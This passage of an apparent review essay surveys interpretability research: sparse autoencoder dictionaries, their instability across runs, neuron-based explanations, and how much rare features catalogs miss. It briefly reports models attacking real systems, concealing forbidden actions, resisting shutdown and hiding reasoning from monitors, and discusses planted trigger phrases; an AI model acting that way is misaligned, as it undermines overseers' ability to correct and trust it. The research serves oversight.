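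Casper admired the experiments but thought they relied too much on selected examples. He thought a fairer test of steering would start with a list of changes chosen by someone else, then compare sparse autoencoders with fine-tuning, ordinary steering and other ways of making them. He acknowledged that the comparison would be awkward, because a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computing power to train but little to use afterward.

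Casper also worried that publicity for the work made models seem better understood than they were, and pointed to a policy memo that dismissed concerns about "black box" AI by claiming that recent advances had solved the problem. Readers replied that Anthropic's researchers had made no such claim, and Casper largely accepted this. Others defended the paper by arguing that someone had to find out whether the method worked on a large model, and that independent researchers could not have run that experiment. This is a fair defense of the research, but it doesn't answer the criticism that nobody had shown the dictionary would help an auditor.

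### Anthropic changes its priorities

On December 3, 2026, the team that had built the Sonnet dictionaries also announced a change in priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus had historically been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team had moved substantially toward work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think and generalize, at several levels of abstraction.

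Lindsey argues that developers need help now to understand misaligned behavior, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, or what in its situation led it to act that way, and its internal activations may help answer this.

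Models are also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes reading a model's reasoning, one of the pragmatists' easiest methods, less useful. DeepMind could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown because the model's confusion was visible in its written reasoning. If a future model leaves out the relevant steps, researchers will have to look at its activations.

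These reasons are equally consistent with Anthropic having abandoned full understanding and having only postponed it. They would justify a delay even if the team still thought the goal achievable, because the team has to address present-day incidents before a complete theory is available. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind are more explicit. Asked in effect whether they are giving up, they answer "Maybe?" and agree that in a strictly technical sense they are giving up on complete reverse-engineering. They still consider it a reasonable bet for some researchers, and can't rule out that it would work with enough time and investment.

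### Would short-term results select against understanding?

Critics of this approach worry that it will discard research that might eventually explain how models work. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh points out that a method's effect on a safety metric doesn't show how much it reveals about the model. If metrics decide which projects continue, projects that reveal something important but improve no metric will end. Interpretability research is at a further disadvantage because it competes with simple methods that avoid the slow, resource-intensive work of studying a model's internals.

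yogesh gives the example of natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. They train Claude to translate activations into ordinary sentences, such as a statement that the model suspects a test. Anthropic warns that nobody can tell which part of the activation produced the explanation, and that the translation may describe something that isn't there. A tool like this might do well on a monitoring task without giving anyone an account of the mechanism. It might also be unsafe to rely on, if it invents the thoughts that an auditor hopes to detect.

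In the discussion of DeepMind's post, a commenter called Richard argues more broadly that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that their uses are almost impossible to foresee. He says Isaac Newton and Charles Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to prove useful within ten years. He also fears that new researchers will give up on a fundamental understanding of intelligence before they know what they are giving up.

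Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can test understanding directly. A researcher who thinks a mechanism causes a behavior can predict what changing that mechanism will do, then test the prediction by making the change. Researchers can also train a hidden goal into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. For curiosity-driven work, the team recommends setting a time limit, often two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the new insight makes a difference. They would welcome a complicated method, including full reverse-engineering, if it were shown to work.

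This answers part of yogesh's objection well. If a translator of activations invents thoughts, its descriptions should fail to predict what the model does next, and a well-designed task would expose that. But Nanda and colleagues themselves warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a badly designed benchmark by catching only models that openly write about lying.

It is less convincing against the argument from Newton and Darwin, because some discoveries would not pass any useful test for years. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue it. But it argues that too many researchers already prefer such work, so the next person choosing a project should probably pick something more practical. Other commenters add that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk from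 AI without solving the whole problem.

Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the conflict isn't always sharp. Nanda and colleagues say that Lindsey's team usually explores an interesting behavior freely, and finds measurable tasks more useful for checking the final result than for guiding the research. But even successful targeted tools would not support a claim that something is absent from a model, and Nanda doesn't expect interpretability to support such a claim.

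### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about how long research should take to pay off, which no experiment can settle. The rest depends on facts about models and methods:

1. **Whether a model has one definite set of features.** Enumerative safety requires one. Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts, and expects a feature's meaning to vary with the circuit that uses it. Nanda and colleagues expect a legible part that researchers can describe and a messy remainder that they may never be able to list.
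2. **Whether larger dictionaries would approach completeness.** The smooth improvement that Templeton and colleagues found gives supporters of catalogs some hope. DeepMind's team sees a stubborn reconstruction error. If Smith is right about tacit knowledge, even a dictionary with no error could leave out something the model knows.
3. **Whether a label describes what a feature does.** Supporters of catalogs can point to labels that correctly predicted the effects of steering. People who study mechanisms expect such labels to fail for internal variables like the loop counter. Pragmatists would trust a label only as far as it helps with a task.
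4. **Whether dangerous behavior has to pass through features that an auditor could name.** A guarantee from a catalog depends on this. Smith's argument implies that a model could pursue a goal or deceive someone without a feature for either. Pragmatists need only find a usable signal for the particular danger they are working on.
5. **Whether anyone can work out the mechanisms of a frontier model.** Supporters of catalogs hope that a good list of parts will make this manageable. Those who put mechanisms first think that researchers may have to find the circuits before they can identify the right parts, and DeepMind's team considers anything close to a full account out of reach.
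6. **Whether catalogs help auditors find problems that cheaper methods miss.** Their supporters expect the greatest benefit where nobody knew what to look for, and DeepMind's team agrees that dictionaries are useful there, but prefers simpler tools for a known target. On Smith's view, a catalog can supply evidence that a danger exists, but finding nothing in it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

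## Is there one correct list of features?

A catalog can be complete only if there is a definite set of features to list. If two equally good dictionaries of the same model list different features, an auditor who searches one for deception can't assume the other would give the same answer. Researchers have tested whether dictionaries agree by comparing ones of different sizes and ones from repeated training runs. The results are strong evidence against treating any existing dictionary as the correct list, but it is much less clear from them whether a correct list exists. Some researchers now argue that the model's own neurons are that list.

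### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They developed a method called stitching to compare the autoencoders.

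Stitching moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. For example, the researchers take a latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary and add its contribution to the reconstruction from the 768-latent dictionary. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and adding the latent counts it twice, so the researchers swap the overlapping latents instead of adding new ones. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents whose closest match in the smaller dictionary scored below 0.7 tended to reduce the error.

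The 1,536-latent dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbors in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger dictionary's error also rises on this text, but by half as much. So the smaller dictionary is missing something, rather than just describing it more coarsely. 657 of the larger dictionary's latents have no close match in the smaller one, and on average they show the same pattern.

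Leask and colleagues could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the new latents and swapping the overlapping ones, and the error fell on average at each step. This is compatible with dictionaries that grow toward a complete list. But some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller ones at once, as if each were a combination of them.

To look for the parts, the team trained a meta-autoencoder on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

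The sparsity penalty explains why a dictionary would learn such bundles. Describing Einstein with separate latents means activating several of them, while using a dedicated latent means activating only one. As a dictionary grows, it has room to add both missing information and new bundles of information it already had, and the training loss does not distinguish between the two.

When GPT-4o-mini was given only the labels of a latent's meta-latents, it picked the latent's own label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. "Famous German scientist" fits Max Planck as well as Einstein, and the missing 45% may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that latents share parts than that they are nothing but the sum of those parts. Leask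 and colleagues did not test dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

### Repeated training runs

An auditor might accept dictionary size as a matter of judgment, but it is harder to justify a list of features that changes with the random seed, which sets only the starting values for training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize overall similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both produced that match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

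On one layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many dictionaries were trained.

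Many of these orphans are hard to interpret, but some have clear meanings. One run produced a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, whose label scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to stray characters inside longer words. Anyone with only the other run would have had no sign that the first latent was missing.

The amount of overlap depends on the design. Older ReLU autoencoders overlap with each other more than TopK ones do, and earlier studies of small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents recurred. Longer training also increases overlap. But larger dictionaries overlapped less, which counts against the expectation that bigger dictionaries converge on the true list.

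Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations and shouldn't be read as an exhaustive, universal list. That seems right about any single dictionary, but such a list could still exist. If a model had ten million features and each run found a different hundred thousand of them, two dictionaries could disagree almost completely and both be correct. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training problem, which has many different solutions that no small adjustment can improve. This explanation is about how training finds features, so it doesn't settle whether a universal list exists.

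In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the latents that fail to recur by estimating, for each latent, the probability that a similar one would appear in a new run. The stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial details of the text. Their directions differ from run to run but tend to lie in the same lower-dimensional regions of the activation space, so they are not pure noise. Different sets of directions can describe the same region, and there may be no fact about which set is the right one.

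This partly supports the case for catalogs, since the core of a dictionary looks reproducible. It gives less support to a claim that a model has no dangerous features, because a dangerous feature could be as rare as the superficial ones.

### Splitting, absorption and attempts to prevent them

Even a stable dictionary can divide concepts in ways that mislead readers of its labels. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow latents where a smaller one had a single broad latent. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, one for letters in base64, one for digits in base64 and one for text encoded in base64. An auditor could still find all three by searching for "base64", but nobody could say whether the model has one base64 feature, three or four.

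Feature absorption is harder to spot because the broad latent remains but misses some cases. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a dictionary with one latent for words starting with L and another for the token "lion". On "lion", the specific latent is active and the general one may not be. The specific latent's direction can already include the "starts with L" part, so activating both would increase the sparsity penalty for no gain. If an auditor monitors a latent labeled "dangerous pathogens" in a dictionary that also has one for anthrax, the monitor could work on every pathogen except anthrax, and its label would still look correct on nearly all the examples.

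Bart Bussmann, who co-wrote the stitching study, later helped design Matryoshka autoencoders to address this. They use a series of nested dictionaries, and training requires each one, starting with the smallest, to rebuild each activation as well as it can by itself. The latents in the smaller dictionaries have to stay general because there are no specific latents there to fill their gaps. This directly targets the cause of absorption. But the designer chooses the number of levels and their sizes, so a tidy hierarchy is weak evidence that the model organizes its concepts at those levels.

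Other researchers try to make the runs agree. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier work that improved two autoencoders by training them together and forcing their latents to align. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the distinct latents from several runs and used them to build more stable dictionaries that explained as much variance as before. An auditor would want both improvements, but agreement imposed by the training method is weaker evidence about the model than agreement between independent runs.

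### A theory in which the list is unique

Others defend the idea of a correct list outright, and blame its apparent instability on dictionaries that are too small or too restricted. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that the model builds every representation from a fixed set of M directions:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the model's representation of the text x, aᵢ is the direction for feature i, and zᵢ(x) is that feature's strength, which is zero if the feature is absent. At most K strengths are above zero for any one text. Peng and colleagues call the features atomic.

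They then proved that the list is unique under two conditions, in the sense that any other dictionary that has M directions, uses at most K at a time and describes every representation exactly must be the same dictionary in a different order. The first condition is that the directions overlap so little that the representation alone determines the strengths. The second is that the texts include every combination of K features, with strengths that vary independently. For some texts, a shorter dictionary would need at least 2K active features, and a dictionary of any length would need at least K.

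Smith's example of colored shapes illustrates the second condition. A dictionary of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", is sparser than a dictionary of the six separate features because it needs one active latent per object instead of two. But each combination is a single direction with a fixed ratio of color to shape, so the nine-item dictionary can't match every mixture if the strengths of the color and the shape vary independently. If the strengths never vary, both dictionaries describe the data perfectly, and the activations give no reason to prefer either one.

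Real text does not contain every combination of features; for example, no word starts with both L and M. The theorem also doesn't rule out longer lists that use K or more features at a time. Peng and colleagues get a weaker result for features that come in hierarchies, where "dog" is never active without "animal". Several sets of directions can then describe the same data, though each feature is active in the same cases in every set.

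A second theorem concerns dictionaries too small to hold every feature. With the right sparsity, they should recover true features, starting with the most common. The guarantee covers only features that are common compared with all the omitted ones combined. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common is a hundred times rarer than the first, the guaranteed number grows with the square root of the dictionary's size. A dictionary 100 times larger is then guaranteed to contain only about ten times as many true features. Simulated dictionaries did much better than the guarantee, but in either case the rarest features are recovered last.

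The theory also offers an explanation for splitting. Suppose a family of features consists of "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for one latent learns something close to "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet dog" and "pet cat", and no latent covers pets in general. With room for three, it can learn all three features. The general latent should therefore disappear as dictionaries grow and then return. We wouldn't expect it to return if larger dictionaries only divided concepts more finely.

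Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector so that computers can compare texts by meaning. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and used the same similarity threshold of 0.7 as Paulo and Belrose.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Latents in small dictionaries persist in all larger ones | About 70% of the directions in 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary |
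| Dictionaries trained on different text share latents | 26% to 59% of directions matched, against at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method |
| Large dictionaries contain both general and specific features | For word beginnings, places and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes |

They also found that a general latent for words beginning with "a" became less reliable as the dictionary grew and narrower latents for "ab" and "ap" took over, but recovered at the largest sizes. When they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest, its reliability no longer dipped. Much of the splitting in earlier work may therefore come from sparsity limits that were too tight, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the Sonnet dictionaries had this problem. On their account, a latent like the one for Einstein could be a "molecule"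 that a better dictionary would separate into atoms.

This is the best evidence so far that dictionaries find something definite. It is strongest for common features, and even in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, about 30% of latents had no lasting match. The evidence also comes only from embedding models, whose embeddings summarize finished texts. A chatbot's intermediate layers may also hold working variables, such as Smith's loop counter, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing those layers next.

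### The model's own neurons

In 2026 several groups returned to neurons, the units that dictionaries were supposed to replace. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each neuron computes one number and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in total. Finding them doesn't require training a second network, so there is no seed or dictionary size to choose.

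*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that, for subject-verb agreement, a circuit made of neurons can be about as small as one built from sparse autoencoder latents. The usual objection to neurons was that they respond to too many unrelated things, so an explanation in terms of neurons would need far more parts than one in terms of latents. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which a model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct verb's advantage, kept the top contributors, and set all the others to their average activity. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve that advantage almost perfectly.

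Earlier studies reached a different conclusion partly because they measured the MLP's output, which sums its neurons' contributions. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap.

Arora and colleagues then gave a chat version of the model questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The automatic method found 257 important neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions in the set, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with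 the state instead of its capital.

The groups match those that Anthropic's researchers found in a different model with a learned dictionary, which is some evidence that both methods found the same steps. But the 23 neurons were chosen by hand, and steering the group labeled "state" did not change the top answer. The paper also says that a reasonably full circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

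In an essay published in October 2026, Cammarata argues more broadly that the field misread the standard examples of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata had helped to establish those examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts was responding to a V shape that both contain. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design for the apparent mess in its last layer. After changes to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

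For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The audits count the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles", because a neuron can have a different role on each side. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

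Better tools and newer models may explain much of that difference, but the counting rules matter as well. Cammarata says that the share depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one concept. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to Trump's associates. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as a single concept that grew, but a stricter judge might count three. He describes the figures as a rough indication and warns against relying on the exact number.

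Neurons have the granularity problem too. When Cammarata trained versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This looks much like feature splitting, except that the model's training fixed the level of detail and the auditor cannot choose it.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, provides more systematic evidence. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialized blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell the passages that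 activated it from random text with 95% accuracy, although random text is an easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Objections to the neuron view

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports two critics' objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton could be right even if Cammarata's estimates are correct, since a one-line description of each neuron may capture very little of how the network uses that neuron.

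A more specific objection is that the amount to explain grows with the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the 2.9% limit from Tigges and colleagues to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 as the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The higher number is an average of around 4,600 neurons in each of the largest model's 62 layers. The Sonnet dictionaries used fewer than 300 latents per token at the one point in the model they covered, but they left part of each activation unexplained. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an explanation of a single token could have hundreds of thousands of entries.

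*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) answers part of the polysemanticity objection by examining both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. In work for Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to relate neurons in different parts of the model.

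One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output, both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions when judged by the texts that activate it, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. The existing automatic description, based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention John. The 1% finding is therefore compatible with many neurons looking polysemantic when they are labeled from their inputs, as latents are in most catalogs.

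The two sides may also be describing different parts of the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference for reliable computation. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be the natural units for describing the steps of a computation, but researchers would still need dictionaries or something similar to describe the information passed between them.

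### What a list of neurons would settle

It is easy to check whether a list of neurons is complete. Anyone with the weights can count them, two auditors will get the same list, and there is no reconstruction error where a missing entry could go unnoticed. Neurons therefore meet the demand for a definite set better than any dictionary has. But the list covers only the MLP blocks and leaves out attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens.

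But a complete list of neurons doesn't cover everything the model represents. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally stand for related concepts, so a researcher can read the fact from them as a group, but no single entry contains it. A plan to deceive could be spread out in the same way, so an auditor could read all 459,000 labels for Llama 3.1 8B and still miss it.

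A list of neurons resembles the raw sequence of a genome, in that geneticists can agree on every letter of a stretch of DNA and still disagree about whether it does anything. A single DNA letter means almost nothing alone, though, while many neurons have a role that a short phrase can describe. But a label based on inputs can easily miss that role, as the John neuron shows. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) have begun using neurons in audits, choosing them by what they add to the output as well as by what activates them.

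## How much is missing, and could anyone tell?

If a model has one definite set of features, and dictionaries differ only because each captures a different part of it, an auditor would want to know how large each part is. Nobody can give a percentage, because the total is unknown. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has. They didn't know how they would recognize a full set, and they wondered whether this was the right way to think about it. Geneticists are better placed, because although even a minimal genome contains genes whose role they don't know, they can count those genes. Researchers can still check a dictionary against lists of things the model can evidently provide information about, and these checks show that much is missing.

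### Boroughs, elements and fruit

Templeton and colleagues looked for a concept by giving Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. A description of mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while a description of physicists "especially" Feynman just passed.

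Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary trained on it had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

A larger study covered chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 single-word names in each family. Whether a name had its own latent depended closely on how often the name appeared in text like the dictionary's training data. The counts were rough (a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb), but the pattern was similar in all four families. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer names.

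As a rule of thumb, a dictionary with N live latents has about an even chance of including a concept that appears once in every N tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the results by the number of live latents, the curves for all three dictionaries roughly coincided. A dictionary should therefore need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

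The 34-million dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so it had an even chance of including a concept that appears roughly once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 80 times rarer than that. If a phrase planted in a model's training to trigger bad behavior appeared once in ten billion tokens, a dictionary would need ten billion live latents to have an even chance of including it, more than 800 times as many as Sonnet's largest dictionary had. If 65% of the latents were dead, as in the 34-million dictionary, it would need nearly 29 billion in all.

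This extrapolates the rule far beyond the dictionaries it came from. Information can also be present without a latent of its own, because several general latents can together identify something specific. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together identify New York City. But an auditor reading labels one at a time would not find New York City in that catalog, and would be even less likely to notice an unfamiliar trigger.

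Olah reached a similar conclusion by another route in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, there should be at least a hundred times as many features for places as for neighborhoods, and probably more. Olah also suspected that models have features for individual memorized passages, which would be numerous and extremely rare. He compared the unseen features to dark matter, because they could be the vast majority and, without a breakthrough, it may be impossible to find any below a certain frequency. Templeton and colleagues likewise thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features.

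### The price of rarer features

A larger dictionary takes more compute per training token and also needs more data. If the autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, so total compute grows with the square of the dictionary's size. On these assumptions, a dictionary with a billion live latents would take about 7,000 times as much compute as the largest one trained on Sonnet, and one with ten billion would take about 700,000 times as much. These figures are for a single layer, which helps explain why Templeton and colleagues expected full coverage of every layer to take more compute than training Sonnet itself.

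*Gemma Scope* (2024) describes more than 400 published autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap. According to Google DeepMind (2024), training them took about 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Each autoencoder was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, so the once-in-ten-billion trigger phrase would have appeared in its training data between 0.4 and 1.6 times on average, which is hardly enough for the autoencoder to learn it.

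The next release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), extends coverage to every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and provides versions adapted to chat. Its widest single-layer dictionaries, available at four layers of each model, have about a million latents each. If the Sonnet rule carries over, these dictionaries would usually lack a separate latent for anything that occurs less than once in a million tokens.

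Other researchers have made training more efficient. Much of the computation happens in the encoder, which compares each activation with every latent even though very few will be active. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes building the encoder from smaller pieces, and also describes designs that send each token to only part of the dictionary. The interpretability company Goodfire has worked on memory and data collection. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire, describes using less precise arithmetic to fit a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents on a single GPU, in an experiment on one layer in each of two small models. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model. At that rate, even if each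 activation came from a different token, the trigger phrase would appear less than once every three nights on average.

These savings make million-latent dictionaries much easier to produce, but they are small compared with a 700,000-fold increase in the resources required. Changing the training text may be a more promising way to reach rare concepts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized autoencoders for the rare concepts of a chosen subject. Suppose a concept appears once in ten billion tokens overall, but only in virology texts, which make up a thousandth of all text. It then appears once in ten million virology tokens, so a dictionary trained only on virology might need ten million live latents instead of ten billion.

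That calculation assumes that a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text is what matters. Its frequency in the model's own training text could matter instead. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the two because their dictionary's text was so similar to Sonnet's. The auditor also has to choose the subject in advance, which gives up some of a general catalog's advantage in finding dangers nobody thought of.

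### What the reconstruction error contains

Auditors might hope to use the reconstruction error to judge how much the catalog is missing. If the error consisted of undiscovered features, it would shrink toward zero as the catalog neared completion.

Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this idea on dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear formula, which only rescales and adds the activation's numbers. The formula accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. They called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

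As dictionaries grew, with the number of active latents held steady, the linear error shrank. The nonlinear error stayed about the same across a wide range of sizes in the middle layers, though it fell somewhat in some other layers. This suggests that undiscovered features are mostly in the linear part. The researchers found modest further support for this when they trained a new autoencoder on each part separately. The nonlinear one left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear one, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret.

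An auditor can't dismiss the nonlinear error as just noise. Putting it back into the model improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so the later layers use some of what it contains. A weak encoder doesn't seem to be the error's main source. When the researchers kept a dictionary's directions but searched harder for the best latent values, total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part barely changed.

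The error is therefore a poor guide to completeness. It may never reach zero, even for a dictionary that has found every feature it can represent. It can also be small even when a rare but important feature is missing.

### Features that are not single directions

Some features may not fit the format of a dictionary, in which each latent has one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need several dimensions. By their definition, a feature is irreducibly multidimensional if no rotation of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. If latitude and longitude vary independently, for example, a model's representation of location counts as two features.

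In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, and so do the months. Researchers found these circles by grouping latents with similar directions. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them in calendar arithmetic, such as counting forward from a given day. A catalog would divide each circle among several entries, none of which would describe the whole circle.

Curved features might also use up latents that would otherwise go to rare concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points around a circle. Each added latent let the dictionary cover the circle in shorter arcs, and the training loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. If a circular feature occurs often enough in the data, using another latent on it can lower the loss more than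 using that latent on a rare feature.

In one mathematical model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature falls in proportion to 1/n^β when n latents cover it. If β is larger than α, the number of features captured grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only in proportion to N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, for example, 100 times as many latents would capture only about 29 times as many features. In one simulation, a single curved feature, the most common one, took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features.

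Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. When their toy features could vary in strength as well as position, extra latents soon stopped helping. The Sonnet results are also mildly reassuring, because the dictionaries covered rarer names roughly in step with their number of live latents. If arcs had been absorbing most of the new latents, coverage of rarer names should have lagged behind.

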